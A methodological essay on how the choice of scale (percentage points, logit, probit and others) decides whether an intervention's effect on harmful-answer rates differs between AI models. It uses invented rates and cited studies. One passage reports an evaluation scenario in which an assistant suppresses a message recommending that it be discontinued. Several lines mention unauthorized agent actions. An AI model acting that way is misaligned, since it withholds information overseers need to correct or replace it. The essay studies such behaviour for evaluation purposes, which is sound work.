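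Little data bears directly on the part of the curve that matters most. A prompt with no successes in 20 attempts might have a success rate of 0% or 1%, since a 1% prompt would fail all 20 attempts 82% of the time. Over 49 attempts, the 1% prompt would succeed at least once 39% of the time, while the 0% prompt would never succeed. For prompts like these, the prediction comes largely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

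A latent quantity estimated in this way may also differ from what the researcher meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several latent-variable models to a large collection of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor in the standard type of latent-variable model appeared to be a proxy for the language models' size. An estimated "propensity to comply" could likewise reflect how long a model's answers are or how well it understands the prompts.

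All these methods need the outcome of each attempt on each prompt, but published tables usually give only averages. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logs they had were not detailed enough for a reanalysis.

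## Interaction terms in linear, logit and probit regressions

Researchers usually compare the four rates by fitting a regression with a product term, the intervention multiplied by the model, and checking whether its coefficient differs significantly from zero. The choice of regression determines the scale, though researchers often don't mention this.

### What the product term measures

Let T be 1 for trials with the intervention and 0 for trials without it, and let M be 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The regression is

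g(p) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂M + b₃TM,

where p is the chance of a harmful answer and g is the scale, which statisticians call the link function. For model B, the intervention changes g(p) by b₁. For model A, it changes g(p) by b₁ + b₃. The coefficient b₃ is therefore A's effect minus B's on whatever scale the analyst chose. The invented case, in which A falls from 40% to 20% and B from 5% to 1.94%, gives these coefficients:

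| Regression | b₀ | b₁ (effect in B) | b₂ (baseline gap) | b₃ (interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, in percentage points | 5.0 | −3.1 | 35.0 | −16.9 |
| Logit | −2.94 | −0.98 | 2.54 | 0 |
| Probit | −1.64 | −0.42 | 1.39 | −0.17 |

In the logit regression, e raised to the power b₃ is A's odds ratio divided by B's. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004) warn in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that people often misread this ratio of odds ratios as an odds ratio. Here both odds ratios are 0.375, so their ratio is 1 and b₃ is zero.

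Many analysts prefer linear regression because it is easier to interpret. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) studied how prompts steer OpenAI's GPT-5. It crossed two base prompts with three kinds of nudge and recorded which of 21 codes appeared in each hypothesis the model wrote. It used linear regressions with a prompt-by-nudge product term, partly because percentage points make codes easier to compare. But a code that appears in 3% of hypotheses can fall by at most 3 percentage points, however strong the nudge.

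### An interaction in probabilities without a product term

A logit regression can imply an interaction in percentage points even if b₃ is zero. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, made economists aware of this. Write u for the right-hand side of the regression, F for the curve that turns u into a probability, and f for the slope of F. If the two predictors x₁ and x₂ vary continuously, like the strength of an intervention and the size of a model, then the effect of x₁ on the probability is

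(b₁ + b₃x₂) f(u).

Differentiating again with respect to x₂ shows how that effect changes as x₂ grows:

b₃ f(u) + (b₁ + b₃x₂)(b₂ + b₃x₁) f′(u).

The second term comes from the curvature of F, and it remains when b₃ is zero. For the logistic curve, f(u) is p(1 − p) and f′(u) is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so without a product term the interaction in probabilities is

b₁b₂ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

If the intervention lowers the rate (b₁ < 0) and x₂ raises it (b₂ > 0), this is negative when the rate is below 50% and positive when it is above 50%. The model that misbehaves more therefore appears more responsive to the intervention when both models seldom misbehave, and less responsive when both usually do.

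With two models and an on-off intervention, the interaction in percentage points is calculated by subtracting predicted rates instead of differentiating. In the invented case it is −16.9 points, although the logit interaction is zero. The two interactions can also have opposite signs. If B's treated rate were 1.5%, the logit interaction would be +0.26, meaning a larger fall in B, while the interaction in percentage points would be −16.5, meaning a larger fall in A.

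Norton and colleagues describe a review of 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly. Mize (2019), who regards probabilities as the natural metric for such outcomes, found that 50 of 53 sociology articles had judged the interaction by the product term alone. But these are errors only if the researchers wanted to make a claim about probabilities. The web page *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* objects that if interactions are judged in probabilities, two groups with different baselines will always show one in a large enough sample, even when the model has no product term. Its example is a logit regression of 563,089 San Francisco traffic stops. Without the product term, the model still estimated that the racial gap in vehicle searches was 4.8 percentage points larger for men than for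 women, a difference 44 standard errors from zero.

The objection holds except when two models' rates mirror each other around 50%. For example, if one model's rate falls from 70% to 50% and the other's from 50% to 30%, both fall by 20 percentage points, or 0.85 logits.

Political scientists have argued over whether the product term is needed. Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010), in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, hold that a significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for an interaction in probabilities. Rainey (2016), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, replies that leaving the term out biases researchers towards finding an interaction. A small example supports Rainey. Suppose the observed rates fall from 40% to 30% in model A and from 20% to 10% in model B, with equal numbers of trials. A logit regression without the product term has to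 give both models the same odds ratio. Its best fit shows a fall of 12.9 points in A and 7.1 in B, although the observed fall is 10 points in both.

### What more data does

With 500 trials in each cell, the interaction of −16.9 points in the invented case has a standard error of 3.1. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z of about −5.5. The logit interaction is zero, with a standard error of 0.41. The next table repeats the calculation for larger samples, assuming the observed rates stay the same. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level, and a negative value means a larger fall in A.

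| Scale | Interaction | z, 500 trials per cell | z, 5,000 trials | z, 50,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −16.9 | −5.5 | −17.5 | −55.4 |
| Probit | −0.17 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −9.1 |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.14 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Log ratio | 0.26 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

With 500 trials, only one scale gives a significant result, so a reader could still attribute the disagreement to noise. With 50,000 trials, two scales show beyond reasonable doubt that the intervention has a larger effect on A, two show that it has a larger effect on B, and on the logit scale A's odds ratio is within about 8% of B's. Larger samples shrink the standard errors but do not change the interactions.

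The same thing happens in real data. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* uses political donations by 46,510 professors to test whether a district's Republican lean is more strongly related to donating to a Republican among men or among women. In a linear regression, each point of lean is associated with a rise in the share donating to a Republican of 0.22 percentage points among men and 0.13 among women. In a logit regression, the slopes are 0.028 for men and 0.039 for women. The two product terms have opposite signs, and both are significant at the 0.1% level.

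### How often the wrong link gives a false interaction

In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated data with no true interaction. They drew two uncorrelated predictors from normal distributions, generated an outcome from them, and fitted a linear regression with a product term. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each setting, with sample sizes from 250 to 1,000.

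For binary outcomes, the simulated data came from a logit model. When a case with average predictors had a 50% chance of the outcome, the linear regression gave false interactions at about the nominal 5% rate. When that chance was 88%, the rate was far above 5% and rose with the sample size, while a logit regression stayed at 5%. With both main effects set to 1, the linear regression gave too many false interactions at every sample size once the prevalence passed 75%. With weaker main effects, small samples were less affected. The pattern arises because a series expansion of the logistic curve contains the term −b₀b₁b₂x₁x₂/8, which a linear regression detects as an interaction. This term is zero when b₀ is zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance of the outcome.

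Their exact error rates depend on settings that do not match a comparison of two language models, but we can roughly estimate the rates for such a comparison from the invented example. If the two models have equal true odds ratios and the rates in that example, a linear regression gives a significant interaction about 42% of the time with 50 trials per cell, 70% with 100, and more than 99.9% with 500.

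Domingue and colleagues tested three other types of outcome:

- For counts, the linear regression gave false interactions when both main effects were sizeable. Poisson regression, which uses a logarithmic link, did not.
- For censored scores, in which every value below a floor is recorded as the floor, even modest censoring gave false interactions. A Tobit regression, which models the floor, removed them.
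- For scores on an unevenly stretched scale, the linear regression failed too, and there was no standard remedy because in practice nobody knows the stretching function.

Robust standard errors do not help, because the estimates themselves are inaccurate. Domingue and colleagues also cite a study of depression in UK Biobank, a large British health database, where the interaction between genetic risk and trauma was significant in a linear regression but not in a logit regression.

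An AI agent can take several harmful actions in one task, so the outcome may be a count. Suppose an intervention halves the average number of unauthorized actions per task, from 8 to 4 in one agent and from 2 to 1 in another. The product term is zero in a Poisson regression and −3 in a linear regression. McCabe, Halvorson and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting interaction effects in generalized linear models of nonlinear probabilities and counts*, extend Ai and Norton's argument to counts. Their software, modglm, computes the cross-derivative for two continuous predictors, the double difference for two discrete ones, and a combination of these for one of each. With a log link and no product term, the cross-derivative is b₁b₂eᵘ. Unlike the logit version, this never changes sign, so the agent with more incidents always shows the larger drop in incidents.

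An example in the lecture slides *All Interactions Are Wrong (?)*, by Enrico Toffalini and colleagues, shows that the interaction comes from the choice of link function rather than the assumed error distribution. They simulated counts of mistakes by 250 children in two groups, with no interaction on the logarithmic scale. Poisson regression found no interaction (p = 0.73), and neither did a regression that wrongly assumed normal errors but kept the logarithmic link (p = 0.48). An ordinary linear regression, without that link, did find one (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²).

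All these false positives are false only relative to the scale that generated the data. If Domingue and colleagues had generated their data with equal effects in percentage points, the logit regression would have produced the false positives. For example, if the true rates fall from 40% to 30% in one model and from 20% to 10% in another, the logit interaction has an expected z of about 5 with 5,000 trials per cell. A researcher running a simulation knows which link is correct, but no one knows this for a language model's harmful answers.

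### Mechanical and conceptual interactions

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes mechanical from conceptual interactions as a way to decide which result to believe. A mechanical interaction comes from the nonlinear scale. In his example, how much house buyers like the kitchen doesn't affect how much they care about closets, but someone who loves the kitchen is already almost certain to buy, so better closets can barely raise the probability. In a conceptual interaction, the variables really influence each other's effects. He says the product term in a logit regression captures only the conceptual interaction, while the change in probability combines both.

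The logit product term and the interaction measured in probabilities can have opposite signs. In one of Simonsohn's examples, the product term is +0.25, but raising one variable reduces the other's effect by 8 percentage points in one part of the range and increases it by 11 in another. Ai and Norton recommend computing the interaction for every observation and reporting the average. Simonsohn agrees with the econometrician William Greene's objection that averaging +11 and −8 to get +1.5 gives the reader very little information.

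His advice depends on the research question. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework. If the question is whether the messages produce more A grades, it matters that strong students would have gotten an A anyway, and the analyst should compare probabilities. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students are in class, the ceiling on grades is a nuisance, and the analyst should use the coefficient. He adds that switching to a linear regression hides the problem without fixing it.

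*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) still uses the distinction, applying it to models of how social networks change. The distinction describes well what can go wrong, but the analyst still has to choose a curve. The logit coefficient isolates the conceptual interaction only if the logistic curve correctly links propensity to probability. With a normal curve, the invented case does have a conceptual interaction.

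Even the choice between the similar logit and probit curves can matter. Norton and colleagues say that the two would give virtually identical results in their own example, in which two-thirds of adults had visited a doctor. But Toffalini and colleagues simulated data from a probit model without an interaction, in which an average participant's success rate ranged from 50% to 93% across the four cells. In 1,000 simulated experiments with 150 participants and 40 trials per participant, probit regression produced a false interaction in 4.4% of experiments and logit regression in 22.6%.

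### Why model fit does not choose the scale

The data from a two-by-two experiment cannot show which link function is right. Analysts often choose between regressions by their fit, using measures such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a high likelihood and penalizes extra coefficients. Here, however, the regression is saturated, meaning it has four coefficients for four rates. It therefore reproduces the observed rates exactly on any of the usual scales, provided no cell has a zero count that leaves a coefficient without a finite value. The likelihood depends only on the fitted rates, so it is the same for every link.

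Toffalini and colleagues show this with 50,000 simulated response times. Regressions with a logarithmic link and an identity link had the same BIC (689,279.7), but the interaction was 0.6 standard errors from zero in one and 49 in the other.

Without the product term, the models would no longer fit equally well. The invented data would favour the logit, since three logit coefficients reproduce all four rates. But an analyst who chooses a scale by fit in this way has chosen it because the effects are equal on it, and so can't cite the equal effects as a finding.

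More varied data, such as a continuous predictor, can help identify the link by showing part of the curve's shape. In the professors' data, the straight lines visibly miss the observed proportions and even predict negative probabilities for women in the most Democratic districts, which is a reason to prefer logit to linear regression there. Telling logit from probit is much harder. It takes roughly 10,000 trials at a single point on the curve for the largest gap between the two, about 0.9 of a percentage point, to equal two standard errors. The slides also raise the concern, untested at the time, that identifying the link may require a larger sample than the one that produces false interactions.

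The number of trials needed to detect a conflict between the two scales depends on the rates. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) gives an example with rates of 60%, 30% and 80% in three cells. With no interaction, the rate in the fourth cell would be 53.3% on the logit scale and 52.5% on the probit scale. If the true rate were exactly the probit prediction, a researcher would need about 150,000 trials per cell for an 80% chance of a significant logit interaction. In the invented case, where model B's rates are in the tail and the logit interaction is zero, about 4,800 trials per cell give the same chance of a significant probit interaction.

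### Trying several scales and reporting one

Because model fit cannot determine which scale to use, a researcher can run the regression on several scales and report the most interesting result. This raises the false-positive rate by an amount that depends on the baselines.

Suppose the intervention lowers both models' rates from 40% to 20%. The effects are then equal on every scale, and the five tests nearly always agree because they use the same four counts with slightly different weights. A researcher who runs all five and reports any significant result will find a false interaction in about 6.6% of large experiments, compared with 5% with one test.

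With unequal baselines, the five tests address different hypotheses, and at most a few of them can be true together. If the true odds ratios are equal and the rates match the invented case, the same researcher will find an interaction at least 70% of the time with only 100 trials per cell, because the percentage-point test alone finds one that often. With 5,000 trials per cell and the observed rates in the table, the researcher could report that the intervention works better on A (percentage points or probit), better on B (log ratio), or equally well on both (logit), each with a conventional test.

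Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this. With five tests, the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to 2.58, but the percentage-point interaction has a z of 5.5 with 500 trials per cell. Confidence intervals do not solve it either, because each accounts for sampling error but assumes that its curve is correct. Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2016), in *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes*, simulated the common situation in which theory is too weak to determine the curve, and found that many regressions gave 95% intervals for the strength of an interaction that were far too narrow. Researchers can limit the problem by naming the scale before they see the results and by publishing the four counts, so that readers can compute the interaction on the other scales.

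## Which scale should settle the claim

Naming a scale in advance stops researchers from picking the one that gives the most favourable result, but they still have to decide which scale to name. Some choose percentage points because these correspond to counts of events, and others choose odds ratios. Others take the scale from a model of how the behaviour arises, and some deny that any scale is privileged. Much of their disagreement comes from wanting to support different claims.

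### Percentage points as a count of events

The case for percentage points is best developed in epidemiology, where researchers call differences in risk the additive scale and ratios the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. A hospital with 100 doses can cure 3 extra patients in the first group or 6 in the second. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, so the hospital could not use the ratio to choose between them. If the second group's cure rate rose to 9% instead of 10%, the ratio would be higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but treating the second would still cure more people (5 against 3).

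The argument assumes that the number of events is what matters, that every event counts the same, and that the rates in the study also apply where people will use the treatment. If all three assumptions hold, the conclusion follows by simple arithmetic, without a theory of the disease.

Equal ratios can even be dangerous if readers take them to mean that a risk factor doesn't matter for a decision. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of oral contraceptives, which multiply the risk of a venous blood clot by roughly the same factor in women with and without a mutation called factor V Leiden. Carriers start with about seven times the risk, so the pill causes about seven times as many additional clots per 1,000 carriers as per 1,000 non-carriers.

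Epidemiologists have nevertheless mostly reported ratios. VanderWeele and Knol describe a review of 75 studies from leading journals, in which 61% examined whether an effect varied between groups but only one reported an additive measure. They attribute this to convenience, since standard software reports the multiplicative result automatically. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) suggest two other reasons, that case-control studies have historically been common and that people believe multiplicative effects reflect the underlying biology. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, prefer the additive scale for public health, but note that the CONSORT and STROBE reporting guidelines recommend giving both absolute and relative effects.

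An operator who knows how many harmful requests each model receives can apply the argument directly, by multiplying that number by the fall in percentage points, which measures the benefit per request. In the invented case, the intervention lowers model A's rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20% and model B's from 5% to 1.94%. If A receives 2,000 harmful requests a week and B receives 50,000, the intervention prevents 400 harmful answers a week from A and about 1,530 from B, although A's fall in percentage points is much larger. The example with 100 doses leaves out this multiplication because the number of patients treated is the same in both groups.

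The third premise fails when the benchmark's prompts are more provocative than those of ordinary users. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 40% of the benchmark's requests but to 1% of requests in deployment, or 1,000 in every 100,000. The number of those harmful answers that the intervention prevents depends on which measure of its effect carries over from the benchmark.

| Effect that carries over | Treated rate in deployment | Harmful answers prevented |
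|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −19% (impossible) | None can be given |
| Log ratio | 0.50% | 500 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.44% | 560 |
| Logit | 0.38% | 620 |
| Probit | 0.18% | 820 |

A forecast of events in a new setting therefore needs a scale on which the effect stays constant as the base rate changes. The operator applies the effect on that scale, then converts the result to percentage points to count events. Rohrer and Arslan's simulated mentoring programme shows how the choice of scale can reverse a decision. Mentoring prevented 13.9 resignations per 100 on-site staff and 3.4 per 100 remote staff, so a company short of mentors should have given them to on-site staff. But on-site staff were quitting so often because of a pandemic. If their quitting rate later fell to that of remote staff, and mentoring kept its effect in logits, it would prevent only about 2 resignations per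 100 on-site staff, so the company should then switch its mentors to remote staff.

### Whether probability is the natural metric

Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, also chooses the probability scale, but from the premise that an outcome has a natural metric. In Mize's example, 40% of men and 60% of women voted, and the odds (0.67 and 1.50), odds ratio (2.25) and log-odds difference (0.81) all require further calculation from these proportions. Mize adds that predicted probabilities avoid the identification problem of logit and probit coefficients, whose size depends on the unknown spread of the noise.

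Mize presents the natural metric as an assumption. The editors of the *American Sociological Review* went further in 2018 and told contributors that "the case is closed" against judging interactions by the product term. Grossmann objects that Mize and others who work in probabilities assume what is in dispute. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* also disagrees with the editors, chiefly because under their rule groups with different baselines will almost always show an interaction.

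That last objection matters little to someone who counts events. If an intervention prevents more harmful answers in one model only because that model gave more of them to begin with, it still prevents more. The objection does hold against anyone who infers that the model responds more strongly. Calling probability natural also doesn't settle which probability to use. In the invented case, the chance of a harmful answer to one request falls more in A, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten requests falls more in B.

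### The argument for odds ratios

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute chose the logit scale to study unsanctioned behaviour by AI models. For example, an assistant that picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive might suppress one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of 11 test environments and fitted logistic regressions to more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. They wanted to infer latent properties, such as a propensity for self-preservation, and thought changes in behaviour would reveal more about these than absolute rates.

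They first argue for odds ratios by comparing two rises of four percentage points. They consider the rise from 1% to 5% much more significant in relative terms than the one from 50% to 54%. They then list four changes that each roughly double the odds and so should count as about equal, which they call a desirable property. The table shows the size of each change on the five usual scales.

| Change | Percentage points | Log ratio | Logit | Probit | Complementary log-log |
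|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The four changes are about equal only in logits. In probits, the change from 33% to 50% is about 60% larger than the one from 1% to 2%. On the complementary log-log scale, it is about 20% smaller, and the change from 96% to 98% is less than a third as large as the one from 1% to 2%. The comparison of 1% to 5% with 50% to 54% is an argument against using percentage points for propensities, but it doesn't favor logits over the other three scales. The first change is larger on all four, by a factor of about 10 in logits, 7 in probits, 14 on the complementary log-log scale and 21 in log ratios.

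The team has a good reason to want a scale that is insensitive to the base rate. Their first test environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they modified the environments until the behaviour appeared. A rate of 5% in such an environment partly reflects how strongly the researchers modified it to elicit the behaviour. But it takes evidence to show that the logit, rather than the probit, removes this influence.

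Symmetry gives the logit some further support. Anyone who thinks that counting refusals should give the same ranking as counting compliance needs a scale that treats a behaviour and its absence alike. This rules out the log ratio and the complementary log-log, but not the probit. Bayes' rule supports the logit specifically, but only if the intervention works like evidence and the model's answers follow its updated odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found for some kinds of steering within one model.

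There is also indirect evidence from medicine, where researchers have checked which measure varies least between trials of the same treatment. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 meta-analyses in which effects differed significantly between trials in 47% of them when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. In another set of 78 meta-analyses, the shares were 35% for risk differences, 29% for odds ratios and 27% for risk ratios. Relative measures therefore seem somewhat more consistent between trials, though VanderWeele and Knol warn that the tests may have had less power on those scales. The results also give no reason to prefer odds ratios to risk ratios, and language models may not resemble patients in this respect.

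The choice of scale matters most when comparing models with different baselines, because it can change which effect is larger. If two changes to one environment start from the same baseline in the same model, the one with the higher treated rate has the larger effect on every increasing scale, and using the logit changes only how much larger it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues express more confidence in their analysis of individual models than in their comparisons between models, and the scale problem is another reason for that caution.

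### Are probability differences robust near a ceiling?

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, made the opposite choice. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much worse people sort words when the categories are paired against a stereotype. Three language models assigned words to one of two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". In a second block, the pairings went against the stereotype. Each block had 80 words per topic, and interference was the drop, from the first block to the second, in the share of words a model sorted correctly.

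For gender and career, the drop was 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet-4 (95% interval 2.6 to 17.3), 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.2 to 4.9) and 0.4 in GPT-5 (−0.3 to 1.7). Cohen and Kincaid conclude that interference depends on the model and that modern systems can largely avoid it. They fitted a logistic regression but reported probability differences, which they describe as interpretable and robust to performance near the ceiling.

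Differences in percentage points are easy to interpret, since 8.6 points is about 7 words out of 80. They also stay finite and stable. If a model sorts all 80 words correctly, its estimated log-odds are infinite, and a single mistake brings them down to about 4.4. The same mistake lowers the percentage by only 1.25 points.

Comparing models requires a stronger kind of robustness, in which the size of the effect doesn't depend on how close a model is to the ceiling. Probability differences lack this robustness, as the next table shows using invented rates that reproduce the three reported drops.

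| Model | With the stereotype | Against the stereotype | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet-4 | 99.5% | 90.9% | 8.6 | 2.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 | 2.91 |
| GPT-5 | 99.98% | 99.58% | 0.4 | 3.05 |

With these rates, the stereotype would shift all three models by about 3 logits. GPT-5 would show almost no interference only because it sorts words so accurately that most of the shift happens where the curve is nearly flat. If all three models instead started at 99%, the drops would be 2.4, 1.0 and 0.3 logits, and the ranking would hold on every increasing scale.

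A test of 80 words cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a model with a true rate of 99.5% or more will most likely sort all 80 correctly. Cohen and Kincaid's data therefore support the claim that GPT-5 makes fewer additional mistakes than Claude Sonnet-4 when the pairings go against the stereotype, but not the claim that the stereotype influences GPT-5 less. Reporting log-odds would not solve this, since they would depend almost entirely on error rates too small for the test to measure.

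### Taking the scale from the process

A model of how the behaviour arises can justify the choice of scale. This justification assumes that the intervention changes a parameter of the process and that researchers know how that parameter determines the measured outcome. They can then infer its value from the outcome and compare changes in the parameter.

The diffusion model of quick decisions, which Wagenmakers and colleagues use as an example, shows how this works. Evidence accumulates at an average speed v, called the drift rate, until it reaches one of two boundaries a distance a apart. The mean response time is

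T + (a/2v) tanh(av/2s²),

where T is the time spent on everything except the decision, and s is the amount of noise. With their values of T = 0.3 seconds, a = 0.14 and s = 0.1, a slowdown from 400 to 450 milliseconds means that the drift rate fell from about 0.70 to 0.47. A slowdown from 600 to 650 milliseconds means a fall from about 0.21 to 0.16. The same 50 milliseconds correspond to a fall in drift rate about five times as large in the first case.

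Several simple processes could produce a harmful answer from a language model, and each has its own scale.

- If a single token decides between complying and refusing, softmax makes the log-odds equal to the difference between the two tokens' scores, divided by the sampling temperature. An intervention that adds a constant to this difference has equal effects in logits.
- If the intervention is a filter that blocks half of all harmful answers, whichever model wrote them, it halves every rate and has equal effects in log ratios. It would take model A from 40% to 20% and model B from 5% to 2.5%.
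- If the behaviour occurs when at least one of many independent attempts succeeds, and the intervention halves the number of attempts, its effects are equal on the complementary log-log scale.

The choice of scale follows from a claim about the system, and researchers can investigate that claim. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* takes a similar view of regression, holding that someone who thinks the logit model best describes how an outcome depends on its predictors should also judge interactions in logits.

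The process is hard to know. Even with a single token, the same change in scores shifts the logits twice as much at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1. Two models may also produce scores with different spreads, so a change of one unit need not mean the same thing in both. And an agent that leaks a document has first written hundreds of tokens, which no one-step formula describes. A defender of this position can reply that readers of an explicit model can at least see which assumption to dispute. Someone who compares raw percentages and then talks about dispositions is also making an assumption, namely that propensity and rate are linearly related.

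### The view that no scale is privileged

Wagenmakers and colleagues accept that reply but doubt that it solves the problem. Because the relation between process and measurement is usually unknown, they conclude that a removable interaction supports a claim only on the scale where the researcher found it.

They answer three proposals for choosing the right scale. One is to pick the transformation that stabilizes the variance, which makes sampling error about the same at every rate, so that the data suit standard tests. They call this a statistical solution that need not have any psychological meaning. For proportions, the classic choice is the arcsine of the square root. In the invented case, it makes A's effect 2.6 times as large as B's, but stabilizing the variance doesn't show that the two models differ that much in any psychological sense.

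Another proposal is to calibrate the measurement to the proper scale, but Wagenmakers and colleagues ask which scale that would be. Drift rate may be a better candidate than response time, but drift rates may arise from the firing of neurons, which depends on chemical changes. Each level has a legitimate scale, and equal effects at one level can be unequal at the next. Language models also have such levels, from internal activations to token scores to whole answers.

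The third proposal is to use a process model. They favour and use this approach, but point out that few researchers have such a model. Even a model that fits well supports conclusions only about its own parameters, because the interaction may disappear at a different level of description.

One could object that this argument would also rule out measuring single effects. Rohrer and Arslan note that the apparent size of any single effect depends on the scale too, yet researchers still measure effects. Operators also have to choose between models, and their decision often determines the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues can accept most of this, because an operator's count of harmful answers is a claim about the observed data. Interactions also differ from single effects, because a change of scale can reverse their sign as well as alter their size.

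Although their premises are more sceptical, they suggest trying several plausible transformations, such as the logit and d′ (a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory) for proportions, and say that a pattern found on all of them deserves more confidence. Rohrer and Arslan likewise see little reason not to report results on every scale that a researcher could justify. In a study that Kowall and colleagues cite, diabetes raised mortality after a heart attack more among depressed patients than among others on both scales, by 25.2 versus 9.8 percentage points and with relative risks of 2.16 versus 1.73. Some other scale could still reverse the ranking, but a critic would have to justify that scale.

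### Three claims that need different evidence

A claim that an intervention "works better" on model A may mean that it prevents more harmful events, shifts A's propensity further, or works through a different mechanism.

To support a claim about events, an operator needs the effect in percentage points, the number of requests and the base rates in deployment. If those base rates differ from the benchmark's, the operator also needs a justified way to carry the effect over. If some harmful answers are much worse than others, the operator should weight them by severity before adding them up. The claim needs no theory of propensity when the test matches the deployment. In the invented case, the intervention does prevent more harmful answers per request from A.

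To make a claim about propensity, a researcher needs a curve that links propensity to the rate, and a reason to think that the same curve, with the same amount of noise, applies to both models. Without knowing the curve, the researcher can still make the claim if one model's interval contains the other's, or more tentatively if the ranking is the same on every plausible curve. The invented case fails both tests, so its four rates don't show which model's propensity moved further.

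Claims about mechanism are even harder to settle. Epidemiologists have a test for one limited kind of mechanism, in which an outcome requires two causes together. VanderWeele and Knol explain that if the rate with both causes exceeds the sum of the rates with the first alone, the second alone, and neither, some individuals must have the outcome only when both are present. The test doesn't assume a direction for either effect, but it does assume that the effects are unconfounded.

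The invented case passes this test if the two causes are being model A and lacking the intervention. Suppose both models receive the same 100 requests, and each always gives the same answer to a given request under the same condition. Model A gives 40 harmful answers without the intervention. Of those 40 requests, at most 20 also get a harmful answer from A with the intervention, at most 5 from B without it, and at most 2 from B with it. So at least 13 requests get a harmful answer only from A without the intervention. Yet the effects are equal in logits, so the intervention could be doing the same thing inside both models. Passing the test shows that both conditions matter for some requests, but not that the intervention works differently in A.

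A nonremovable interaction doesn't establish that the instruction works through different mechanisms in the two models either. If A falls from 50% to 10% and B from 45% to 38%, the same mechanism may act more strongly in A. Effects in opposite directions are more suggestive of different mechanisms, but researchers would still need to observe the intermediate steps, for example by checking whether the instruction changes how each model recognizes a harmful request or only how it responds to one.

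Even a difference that holds on every scale doesn't show which feature of a model causes it. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug whose effect varies with hair colour because hair colour is correlated with a gene that influences the effect. Doctors could use hair colour to decide whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. Model families likewise differ in size, training data and safety training at once. An operator can use the family name to decide where to apply an intervention, but a developer who wants to know whether safety training made the difference has to vary only the safety training.

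## Experiments with several strengths or equal baselines

A researcher still planning an experiment may be able to avoid choosing a scale. With two models and one intervention, the interaction is usually removable when the baselines are very different. Testing several strengths of the intervention on three or more models can reveal nonremovable differences that no pair of models shows. If the models start from the same rate, the ranking of their effects doesn't depend on the scale.

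### Three models and three strengths

Loftus gives two three-by-three tables of hypothetical rates that differ only in the last cell. Loftus doesn't name the factors, so here the rows stand for three models and the columns for three strengths of an instruction that should make the models refuse harmful requests more often.

| Refusal rate | No instruction | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 50% | 70% | 90% |
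| Model Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Model P | 10% | 35% | 40% (first table) or 55% (second table) |

In both tables, refusals rise with strength in every model, and the models keep the same order at every strength. A change of scale can therefore remove the interaction between any two models at any two strengths. But a single change of scale that makes the instruction's effects equal in all three models exists only for the first table.

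To see why, suppose such a scale g exists. Each cell is then the sum of a level m for the model and an amount s for the strength:

g(rate) = m(model) + s(strength).

Model R with the weak instruction refuses more than model Q with the strong one (70% against 65%), and Q with no instruction refuses more than P with the weak one (45% against 35%). So

m(R) + s(weak) > m(Q) + s(strong)

m(Q) + s(none) > m(P) + s(weak).

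Adding the two lines, m(Q) and s(weak) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

m(R) + s(none) > m(P) + s(strong).

Model R with no instruction must therefore refuse more often than model P with the strong instruction. Measurement theorists call this requirement double cancellation. The first table meets it (50% against 40%), but the second does not (50% against 55%), so no increasing scale can remove the second table's interaction.

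For the first table, there is a scale on which each instruction has the same effect in every model. It replaces the rates 10, 35, 40, 45, 50, 65, 70 and 90% with the numbers 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Model P's values are then 0, 2 and 3, model Q's are 4, 6 and 7, and model R's are 6, 8 and 9. In every model, the weak instruction adds 2 to the baseline and the strong one adds 3.

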